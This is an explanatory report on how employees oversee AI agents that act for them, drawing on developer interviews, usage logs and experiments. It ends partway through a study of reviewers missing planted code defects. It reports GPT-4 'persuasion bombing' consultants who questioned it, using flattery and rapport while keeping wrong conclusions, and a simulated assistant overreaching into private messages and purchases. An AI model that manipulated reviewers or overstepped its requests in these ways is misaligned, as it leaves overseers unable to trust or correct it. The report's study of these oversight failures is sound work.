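# Human Oversight of AI Agents That Act on Behalf of Employees

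## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on an employee's behalf?

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to approve, watch, correct and rate what software does on their behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as sending email or editing files. Employers have begun giving these agents to office staff, who use them to write messages, arrange meetings, update documents and buy things. The organisation that uses an agent, known as the deployer, often did not develop it and commonly depends on employees to notice the agent's mistakes.

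A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, so a wrong answer does little damage until somebody acts on it. An agent works in a cycle. The model takes in the goal and the current state of the work, picks a step, calls a tool and uses the result to pick the next step, until it finishes or must wait for a person. Each tool call can change something, for example by sending an email, adding a meeting to a colleague's calendar or submitting a form. A person can review these actions before they take effect only if somebody has built that step into the system.

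In a hypothetical example, an account manager at a marketing agency has 20 clients, and each gets a report every Friday on what the agency did, what it spent and how the campaigns performed. Her AI agent collects the figures from the advertising platforms and an internal spreadsheet, searches the week's emails for anything the client asked about, drafts the report in her usual style and sends it from her address. Over 50 working weeks a year, it sends 1,000 reports.

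### Whose authority the agent uses

Delegated authority is the permission an employee or employer gives an agent to act for them. It is partly technical, because business software determines what a program may do by checking whose credentials it carries. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, a guide for developers, describes two arrangements. In the "on-behalf-of" arrangement, the agent receives a token, or temporary digital pass, from the employee and acts as her, with her permissions. In the other, the agent has its own account, which the company directory marks as an agent's. The account has a mailbox, file storage and a place in the organisation chart, but no password.

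Under Microsoft's guidance on agent identities, agents that do tasks on demand for a signed-in user borrow that user's permissions, while agents that run in the background use their own identity. Microsoft advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account, because security rules written for human sign-ins do not apply properly to agents, and routine clean-ups of access rights can lock the agent out by mistake.

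An agent with its own identity can look much like a colleague. Baeke (2026) describes building one that summarises documents in *Autopilots*. People email it or mention it in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and it replies in the same thread. A named manager is responsible for it. The developer can request permissions, such as the right to read mail, but none takes effect until an administrator consents.

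If the agent borrows the account manager's permissions, it can in principle open whatever she can, including contracts unrelated to Friday's reports. Giving the agent a separate identity lets the company grant it less access. It also gives the employer a clearer record of which actor did the work and on whose authority, a benefit Microsoft (2026) promoted when it introduced an agent called Scout in June.

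The client sees none of that. A report sent from the account manager's address is her report, and if it understates the month's spending by £4,000, she has told the client something false. Sending it from an address that plainly belongs to an AI agent would only partly solve this, since the client would still take it as the agency's word. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a firm can be bound by a promise its representative had no permission to make, if the firm's own conduct led the outsider to think otherwise. Software is not a legal person and cannot be a representative in that sense, but clients expect the firm to stand by the software's messages in much the same way.

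### Microsoft's Autopilot

Microsoft's Autopilot is a useful main example because it is designed for office work. In June 2026, the company first used "Autopilots" as its name for always-on agents that act for a user without waiting for a prompt, and presented Scout as the first. It announced the product now called Autopilot on 25 September (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*) and planned a private preview for the end of that month (Millward, 2026, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*). A wider release began on 17 November. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) said Autopilot was starting to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

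*Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026), a technology blogger's account, describes a progression in Microsoft's Copilot range that ends with Autopilot. Copilot Chat answers a question, Copilot Cowork carries out a multi-step task that someone hands over, and Autopilot is given an ongoing goal and keeps working on it for days or weeks.

Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) gives the fullest description of how this works. The employee names the agent and picks from suggested goals. Autopilot maps her commitments, collaborators and work patterns, proposes a plan, and starts once she approves it. It runs in the cloud, even when her laptop is off. It watches for updates in her channels, tracks what people have promised, follows up on conversations and runs recurring tasks. One of Microsoft's examples, a daily status email about a product launch,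 is similar to the account manager's Friday reports.

After the plan, Autopilot consults the user at certain points. It flags decisions, such as a supplier's purchase order with a deadline, and lists the possible actions. In Microsoft's expenses demonstration, it finds the receipts in the inbox and fills in the web form, then checks with the user before submitting it. Quickenden describes another demonstration in which an Autopilot prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them and put them in an editable queue for review. With a queue like that, the user decides whether to read every reply carefully, and 40 is a lot to read that way.

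Administrators can also change the arrangement, for example by choosing whether the agent's actions auto-approve, meaning that the agent acts without asking permission for each step. So someone in the IT department, rather than the account manager, may decide whether she sees a report before the client does.

Autopilot also has memory, which is information that an agent stores about a user or past work and uses in later tasks. Quickenden says this includes priorities, preferences and ways of working, which Autopilot carries across conversations, projects and routines. For the account manager, it might include that one client wants costs on the first page and another wants no pie charts. Autopilot gets the surrounding context from Work IQ, Microsoft's system for picking out what matters in a company's emails, meetings, chats and files.

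As of early December 2026, employees can get Autopilot only if their organisation belongs to Frontier, its administrator has set up usage-based billing, and the administrator's settings give them access. Quickenden notes that the $30 Copilot licence does not cover it. Nearly everything public about Autopilot's behaviour comes from Microsoft's descriptions and staged demonstrations, which show that it can stop and ask but are poor evidence of how reliably it does so when it should.

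Other developers offer similar agents. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released dots, always-on agents that have their own cloud computers, work across a user's connected apps, and ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Microsoft built Scout on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people host a persistent personal agent themselves.

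### In the loop and on the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a device such as a thermostat repeatedly measures something and acts on it. A human in the loop must act, usually by approving or correcting the agent's work, before that work takes effect. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, but the agent proceeds by default.

If the person does nothing, an agent with a human in the loop waits, while an agent with a human on the loop goes ahead. Suppose the account manager is in a meeting all Friday afternoon. With her in the loop, 20 clients wait for their reports until she approves them, but with her on the loop, the agent sends the reports even if they contain errors.

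Some products combine human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. Autopilot keeps the user in the loop by pausing before it submits an expense form. OpenAI's new activity view for dots, which Ortiz describes in *Dots opens up* (2026), puts the user on the loop by letting her monitor background tasks and stop or redirect them. The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry, on Microsoft's earlier agents, reports that users could pause or stop an agent at any time, but that the more autonomous uses involved little user feedback during the task. A stop button helps only if the user is watching, and it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

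People who talk about a human in the loop often mean quite different things by it, because the phrase has at least three histories.

Aircraft have had autopilots since the 1910s. The pilot is there to prevent harm by watching the instruments and taking over when the automation makes an error or meets conditions it cannot handle. This depends on the pilot being alert, knowing how to fly by hand and having time to react.

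In the debate over autonomous weapons, the main question was instead who decides to use force. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a person's command, while one with a human on the loop can select and attack targets by itself, though an operator can override it. Many people who want a human to make the decision would still want this if the weapon never missed, because they think a person should authorise the act and answer for it.

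In machine learning, the phrase means only that a person supplies data. Annotators label pictures. In active learning, the software selects the examples on which a model is least certain, and a person labels them. Chatbot developers have people compare two answers and use their choices to train the model. The developer needs honest and consistent judgements from these people, who are not guarding or authorising anything.

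### One click, three jobs

In office software, when an account manager clicks "approve" on an agent's draft for a client, that click is the last safety check on the figures and authorises a message in her agency's name. The agent may also learn from the click, since a product can treat approval as a sign that the draft was good. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, describes agents that learn continuously from feedback and pick up the user's preferences and the quality of work she expects. Whether an approval without comments counts as feedback depends on the product.

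A click can do one of these jobs well and another badly. If she approves a report without reading it, the agency's systems record it as authorised although nobody has checked it, and any system that learns from the click treats the draft as good. If she rejects a good report because the client has asked for a week's silence during a merger, she has used her authority sensibly, but her click is misleading feedback about report writing. If she approves a dull but accurate report because she wants to go home, the approval is safe enough but overstates the draft's quality. The button records only a yes or a no, while she has three things to judge: whether the report is free of serious error, whether it should go out, and whether it is any good.

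"Engagement" is similarly ambiguous. Product teams often use the word for how often and how long people use a product, which is better called usage. Reviewer engagement is how attentively the reviewer, the person who checks the agent's work, examines it. The reports Microsoft offers to Autopilot's administrators cover adoption, spending, session trends, the most popular tools and AI models, and the most active groups. This information is useful to whoever pays for the product, but an administrator can't tell from it whether anyone read the agent's work.

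An employee can end up using an agent more because she checks its work less carefully. If an account manager spends three minutes on each of her 20 reports, the review takes an hour. If she clicks through them at six seconds each, it takes two minutes, and she has 58 minutes left to give the agent more work.

### Where a person could check the account manager's agent

The approve button is only one place to look. From set-up to long after the email has gone, there are at least nine:

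| Point | Who could check | What they might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Administrator | Access to files the reports do not need; auto-approve left on |
| Plan | Account manager | A former client on the list; the wrong day or recipients |
| Source data | Account manager or an analyst | Last week's spreadsheet; dollars where there should be pounds |
| Draft | Account manager | A wrong total, a clumsy tone, a promise nobody made |
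| Sending | Account manager | The right report attached to the wrong client's email |
| The batch in progress | Account manager | A repeated error, in time to stop the remaining reports |
| After sending | Account manager or client | A mistake that now needs a correction and perhaps an apology |
| Memory | Account manager | A one-off exception that the agent has stored as a standing rule |
| Later sample | Her manager | A slow drift in quality that no single report reveals |

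The early checks take little time for what they cover. A mistake in the plan can spoil all 20 reports, and a few minutes spent reading the plan can fix it for all of them. Source data, drafts and sending need checking for every report. At three minutes per check, that is nine minutes a report and three hours every Friday. This may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save her, so she will probably skip some of the checks.

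## How do employees supervise agents in practice?

Most evidence about which checks people keep and which they skip comes from software developers, who adopted agents earlier than other office staff. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about the coding agents they used at work. A coding agent reads a project's files, writes or changes code, and runs it. All 17 used one at least weekly, and most had programmed for seven years or more.

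The researchers wanted heavy users because they reasoned that whatever defeats an experienced developer will probably defeat other people too. Twelve of the 17 people they interviewed worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. They had not planned this, but developers elsewhere had signed confidentiality agreements and were reluctant to talk. Most of the 17 worked at well-funded firms and rarely had to think about what an agent cost to run, so the interviews show what oversight involves better than they show how common each habit is.

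### Four forms of oversight

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run. They identified four forms of oversight in the answers: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work afterwards.

Before giving the agent a task, some developers began setting limits: they decided how much it could do without asking, forbade certain code libraries, or listed things it must never delete. One kept a file of standing instructions in the project for the agent to read, and revised it constantly. Others kept the default settings, and one had no choice because another team had set the agent up. The main difficulty was that developers often felt they had little real control over how the agent worked. They also knew too little about the agent to choose limits well, and some did not know where their data went.

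In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan before the agent writes any code. They break the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and the developer may write the trickiest lines as a starting point. One participant learned to do this after an agent, left alone, made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later, and the parts did not fit together. It is hard to know how much to spell out. Explaining everything can take longer than doing the work, but agents miss requirements that a colleague would infer, such as security or ease of maintenance, and a developer can't always tell in advance which ones they will miss.

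Live monitoring means following the agent's log of actions or its written reasoning, and pausing it if something looks wrong. The developers rarely did this. Most never read the reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly just glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. When they did notice trouble, it was often from a crude sign, such as a run that had gone on too long. The written reasoning did not reliably show what the agent was doing, and correcting an agent midway often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

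The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it had finished. They compared the old and new code, ran tests, and sometimes had another AI model judge the result. Their main difficulty was that they had not written the code themselves. One spent a long time working out how to make a tiny change, something like a font size. Each correction also meant another full review, because the agent might have altered something else while fixing the fault. Developers put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

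For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers, each using an agent on a task of their own for about 40 minutes, and then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised it. The researchers started from Sheridan's older model of how people supervise aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, which includes a monitoring stage. They had to add a stage called "Wait" because participants insisted that waiting was different from monitoring, since they had turned their attention elsewhere. Some planned the next task or supervised another agent, and one reported sometimes watching YouTube.

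Park and colleagues also studied discussions among developers on Reddit between May and August 2026. In a first batch of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning, and only 73 monitoring. They had picked threads that discussed supervision a lot, and people may not write about the things they spend most time on. Still, the pattern agrees with the interviews. Developers put their effort into planning the task and reviewing the result, and pay little attention while the agent works. Some said that a good enough plan let them leave agents running for days.

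Developers are most likely to be doing something else while the agent works, which complicates any arrangement that puts a human on the loop.

### Four shortcuts in review

Faced with more code than they could read closely, the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts.

Participants checked the agent's plan instead of the code. If the plan looked sound, they assumed that the agent had followed it. One participant reported not caring what the agent did in between.

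Developers trusted code that passed its tests. A software test runs the code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer, so reading test results is much faster than reading the code. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. Oversight would then depend entirely on the tests, which the agent has sometimes written itself.

Employees skimmed the output, the agent's summary of its changes, or the names of the functions it had added, and looked more closely only if something seemed odd. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, then checked the diagram.

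Some developers also trusted agents on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

The researchers at first disagreed about these habits. One saw them as risky shortcuts, the other as ways of coping. They settled on calling them imperfect but necessary, and argued that no user could oversee a fast, complex agent without such habits. That seems right, but much of what the developers relied on (the plan, the summary, the diagram and sometimes the tests) came from the agent whose work they were checking. If an agent has misunderstood the task, all of these can repeat the misunderstanding and still be consistent with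 one another. Researchers would need experiments with known mistakes, rather than interviews, to measure how many errors slip through as a result.

### What changes with experience

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) instead analyzes records of actual use. The samples included 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's Claude models.

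New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions' experience. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

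Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, so a new user can refuse a step they dislike. Once auto-approve is on, users can prevent a step only by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

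The figures would also fit weaker supervision. Suppose the account manager's agent produces each of its 20 Friday reports in one turn, and starts putting a wrong total in two of them every week. In her first month she has to approve every step, so she sees both wrong totals and rejects them without needing to interrupt the agent. Later she switches on auto-approve. She notices one wrong total in time to stop the agent, but the other goes to the client. Her interruption rate has risen from zero to 5%, but she has caught half as many mistakes.

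Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In another 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. In a further 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements.

The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic's comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 before the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. Some of them may have trusted the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

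On the API, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that complex tasks take more steps. If the account manager's agent takes 12 steps per report, approving each of them means 240 clicks every Friday. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

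Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less partly because there was less to correct. This decline is compatible with the rise in interruptions among experienced users, because the staff figure tracks interventions per session at one company as the agent improved, whereas the other figure compares interruptions per turn between newer and more experienced users.

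### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sorted the reasons for these stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
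| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Agents stop far more often because they need a decision or some information than to seek approval. Approval requests, which most people picture when they hear "human in the loop", account for about one stop in nine.

Such questions draw back the attention of a person who has stopped watching. They also take less of the account manager's time than approving every step would. If two spreadsheets give different spending figures for the same week, she can say within seconds which one to use. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and recommends that other developers do the same.

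But an agent can ask only about problems it notices. If it opens last week's spreadsheet and sees nothing wrong, it will carry on. It will not ask whether a client in the middle of a merger wants a report at all unless its files mention the merger. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and the company's figures do not show how often stopping was useful.

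All of Anthropic's results are limited to its own models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude made the classifications, including those of task complexity, human involvement and success. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. On the API they could see only isolated tool calls, so they would miss a person who checked the finished work later. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those calls and for the overwhelming majority of Claude Code use. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data are compatible with that conclusion but do not test it, because nobody compared the harm done with and without such a requirement.

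### How far employers restrict agents

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026 and reported the results in *Agents on a leash* (2026). 59% of respondents said they used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. Outright bans seem less common. Only 28% agreed that policies from their IT or security teams stopped them using agents, while 63% disagreed.

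Stack Overflow also asked how often people let agents complete tasks without intervening. Of those who answered, 36% said never, 24% rarely, 19% sometimes, 15% often and 6% mostly. "Never" meant reviewing all of an agent's output before the agent changed or even opened a file. That standard is demanding, and developers describe a lot of skimming in interviews, so some of the 36% may have reported what they intended to do rather than what they did.

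Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Developers also use AI less where a mistake would do the most damage. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it mainly to write code in familiar areas, and only 20% to release, run or repair live software that customers depend on.

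Employers may be getting more cautious about production systems too. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that allowed some production changes based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. A drop of 19 percentage points in a month is suspiciously large, and a different mix of respondents could explain some of it.

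Meanwhile, reviewers are running short of time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. In 47% of cases, the organisation relied on agents to review their own code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it had a reason to want review to look like a bottleneck.

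### From code to client reports

Much less research covers how people supervise agents in other office work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) introduces PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that divides its work into separate actions that the user can inspect and change as it works. After a preliminary study with eight people, the researchers had 16 people use both PISTA and an ordinary agent. Taking part during the work affected the results, people's understanding of the task, and their view of their own role. The researchers conclude that meaningful oversight of this kind of work depends on users joining in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than on better review afterwards.

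The study was small and tested the researchers' own tool. Developers mostly do the opposite and ignore the middle of a run. This may be because they can test the finished code, whereas someone who receives a finished spreadsheet may only be able to tell how the agent arrived at a number by following its steps.

Some office agents already run with little direction. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar API actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and watching email for urgent messages averaged 7.5, and both scored 1.7 for risk. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was emailing a customer, which the account manager's agent does 20 times every Friday.

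All four forms of oversight can carry over to her reports, though tests help with some much more than others:

| Form of oversight | What the account manager would do | What a test could settle | What she would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Keep the agent out of contracts; have it hold emails as drafts | Whether a trial attempt to open a contract fails | Which files the reports really need |
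| Joint planning | Agree on the sources, the recipients and what each report should cover | Whether the addresses match the client list | What each client cares about this week |
| Live monitoring | Look at the first few reports while the agent works on the rest | Whether a figure has jumped or a run has stalled | Whether the jump is a mistake or real news |
| Review afterwards | Read the drafts before they go out | Whether the totals match the advertising platform | Tone, emphasis and any promises |

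Limits are the easiest to test, because the agent either can or cannot open a given file. Joint planning has no real equivalent of a software test. A program can confirm that the plan names the right 20 clients, but no test can show that a client would rather have heard about the delayed product launch. In live monitoring, alarms show the employee where to look, but she still has to interpret what she sees.

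Tests can cover only part of the review after an agent finishes its work, because they need a right answer fixed in advance. The advertising platform supplies one for the week's spending, but there is none for whether to call a 10% fall in sales "disappointing" or "in line with the season". Anthropic makes a similar point about law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work may take considerable effort, so people may be slower to trust it. They may also trust it for the wrong reason. For example, if a green tick beside each report means that the figures match, the account manager may take it as approval of the whole report, including the sentences that nobody has checked.

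The developers' other shortcuts would tempt her too. She could approve a plan that calls for this week's spreadsheet and never find out that the agent opened last week's. She could skim 20 drafts that all look alike. If a report explains a change in an advertising measure she doesn't fully understand, she may keep the explanation because it sounds right.

Developers also have more time to catch a mistake, because they usually review the agent's work after it has finished but before the code reaches customers. The account manager has that time only if the agent saves its emails as drafts.

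## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. How safe that is depends on the share of mistakes people catch, which the easiest figure to collect does not measure.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because careful reviewers would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were fine.

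### Why an approval rate cannot measure oversight

Suppose the account manager's agent asks her permission for 200 actions, and 10 of them are wrong. If she reads every request carefully, she rejects exactly those 10. If she is barely paying attention, she might reject 10 at random. Either way, she approves 190 of the 200, or 95%.

If 10 of 200 actions are wrong and a reviewer rejects 10 at random, she will catch 10 × 10/200 = 0.5 errors on average. About 59% of the time, she will catch none.

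| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong actions stopped | 10 | 0.5 |
| Wrong actions let through | 0 | 9.5 |
| Good actions blocked | 0 | 9.5 |

Measuring oversight requires the catch rate, which is the share of an agent's wrong actions that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate depends only on how many actions she rejects, not on whether they were wrong. For example, a reviewer who approves 93% of 200 actions rejects 14. If 10 of the 200 were wrong, she may have caught all of them or none. If 30 were wrong, she missed at least 16.

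Employers rarely know how many of an agent's actions were wrong, because they rely on the reviewer to find out. Researchers get around this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in an agent's output to test whether the reviewer notices them.

### Why attention slips

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through on auto-approve, which some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is inside,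 and even a careful reading of the request does not reveal what that code does.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people approve actions within minutes of starting that they probably shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action, each described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

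Those 34 people spent about eight seconds on each decision, and the session took around 11 minutes. They approved roughly 73% of the actions, well below Anthropic's 93%, but that included two in five of the actions nobody had asked for. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which is harmless enough, and no real money or data was at stake. But 35% let it read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

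Another 35 participants wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the assistant should take freely, ask about or never take. They mostly chose "ask", and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect, because their own rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan added some of these participants later without random assignment. Still, seeing fewer prompts did not make people careful, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem. Participants in every group reported feeling a high degree of control.

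Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even the first decision of the day. Anchoring is a slightly different effect, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own answer towards it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Suppose the agent's draft tells a client that the campaign had "a solid week". The account manager might have called the week poor if she had looked at the figures first. After reading the draft, she instead asks herself whether "solid" is defensible, which it usually is.

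She can also lose situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening around the task. If she had compiled the report herself, she would have known that one client paused its advertising on Tuesday. Instead, she sees only a low spending figure in the finished report and can't tell whether it is a mistake. Even if she is rested, sceptical and willing to overrule the agent, she may not have the information she needs to judge its work.

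### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why these problems tend to get worse as machines improve. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, concerned the people who supervise automated industrial systems. The core of her argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
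2. Taking over requires skill, and people keep their skills by using them. The operator now rarely uses hers.
3. It also requires an up-to-date sense of what the system is doing, which the operator used to get from doing the work.
4. The machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator has to step in when the work is hardest, while out of practice and poorly informed.
5. A more reliable machine fails less often and gives her even less practice. The better the automation, the less prepared she is for the cases in which it needs her.

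This argument holds even if the operator is diligent, as long as watching a task is poor practice for doing it. That premise is more plausible for some skills than others. The account manager will probably keep her sense of tone, because she still writes to clients about other things. But after a year without opening the advertising platform, she may well forget how it counts a sale when a customer clicks on two adverts.

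The argument also concerns how ready the person is, rather than how much goes wrong overall. If an agent makes a serious error in 5% of its 1,000 reports a year and the account manager catches 60% of them, 20 bad reports reach clients. If a better agent makes errors in only 1% of reports, and she grows so complacent that she catches just 20% of them, eight reach clients. Her clients are better off even though she catches a smaller share of the errors, unless the remaining errors are much more serious, such as sending one client's figures to a competitor.

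### Do people try less when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proposes an economic version of the irony. Suppose a reviewer can always reach the right answer by checking carefully, but checking takes effort that she values at 0.2 of a correct decision. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it gives her an expected 0.75 and checking gives her 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she does better by following it. The better AI therefore lowers the pair's accuracy from 100% to 85%, even though she chooses sensibly in both cases. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI's certainty varies from case to case, but the reviewer makes the same trade-off.

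To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 12 job applications for practice and then 32 that counted, judging whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he could compare the recruiters' judgments with the candidates' real test scores. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. He dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

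| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the better one, and the evidence for this difference is strong. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time if the AI's quality had no effect (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main result, that people with the better AI performed worse, comes from a second measure that also counts how confident each recruiter was. The group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on that ten-point scale, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls.

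Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the recruiters relied on the AI too little. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, but the recruiters who used it scored 74%, so their interventions made things worse. The results for the perfect AI support his view. Recruiters were told it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overruled it often enough to lose 15 points. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the two imperfect AIs in different words, which may have affected how hard people worked. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

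Dell'Acqua's experiment is therefore good evidence that people look less closely when they expect the AI to be right, but it does little to show that looking more closely would have helped. The recruiters had little information about each candidate, and were told so in the job posting. The account manager is more likely to catch a mistake when she knows something the agent doesn't, such as what a client said on the phone that morning. When she and the agent are looking at the same spreadsheet, her extra ten seconds may help no more than extra time would have helped the recruiters.

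### When a reviewer questions the AI

A reviewer who has doubts can ask the AI to explain itself. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* analysed what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees tried this with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The consultants had to examine a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

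When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and detail to support it. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. After more questioning, it combined these approaches, making new claims to credibility, arguing further and trying harder to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

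The logs record how the model replied, but not whether its replies led to worse decisions. To establish that, researchers would need a comparison group who checked the same answers some other way. Newer models may also behave differently. But the study exposes a weakness in the very common practice of asking a model whether it is sure. If a model defends its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, a good defence is no evidence that the answer is right. The account manager who asks "are you sure about the £12,000?" would learn more by checking the figure in the advertising platform.

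### Mistakes that look fine

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that directly tested how well people review an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an obvious defect, which made an automatic test fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a planted error that passed the test. The researchers told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

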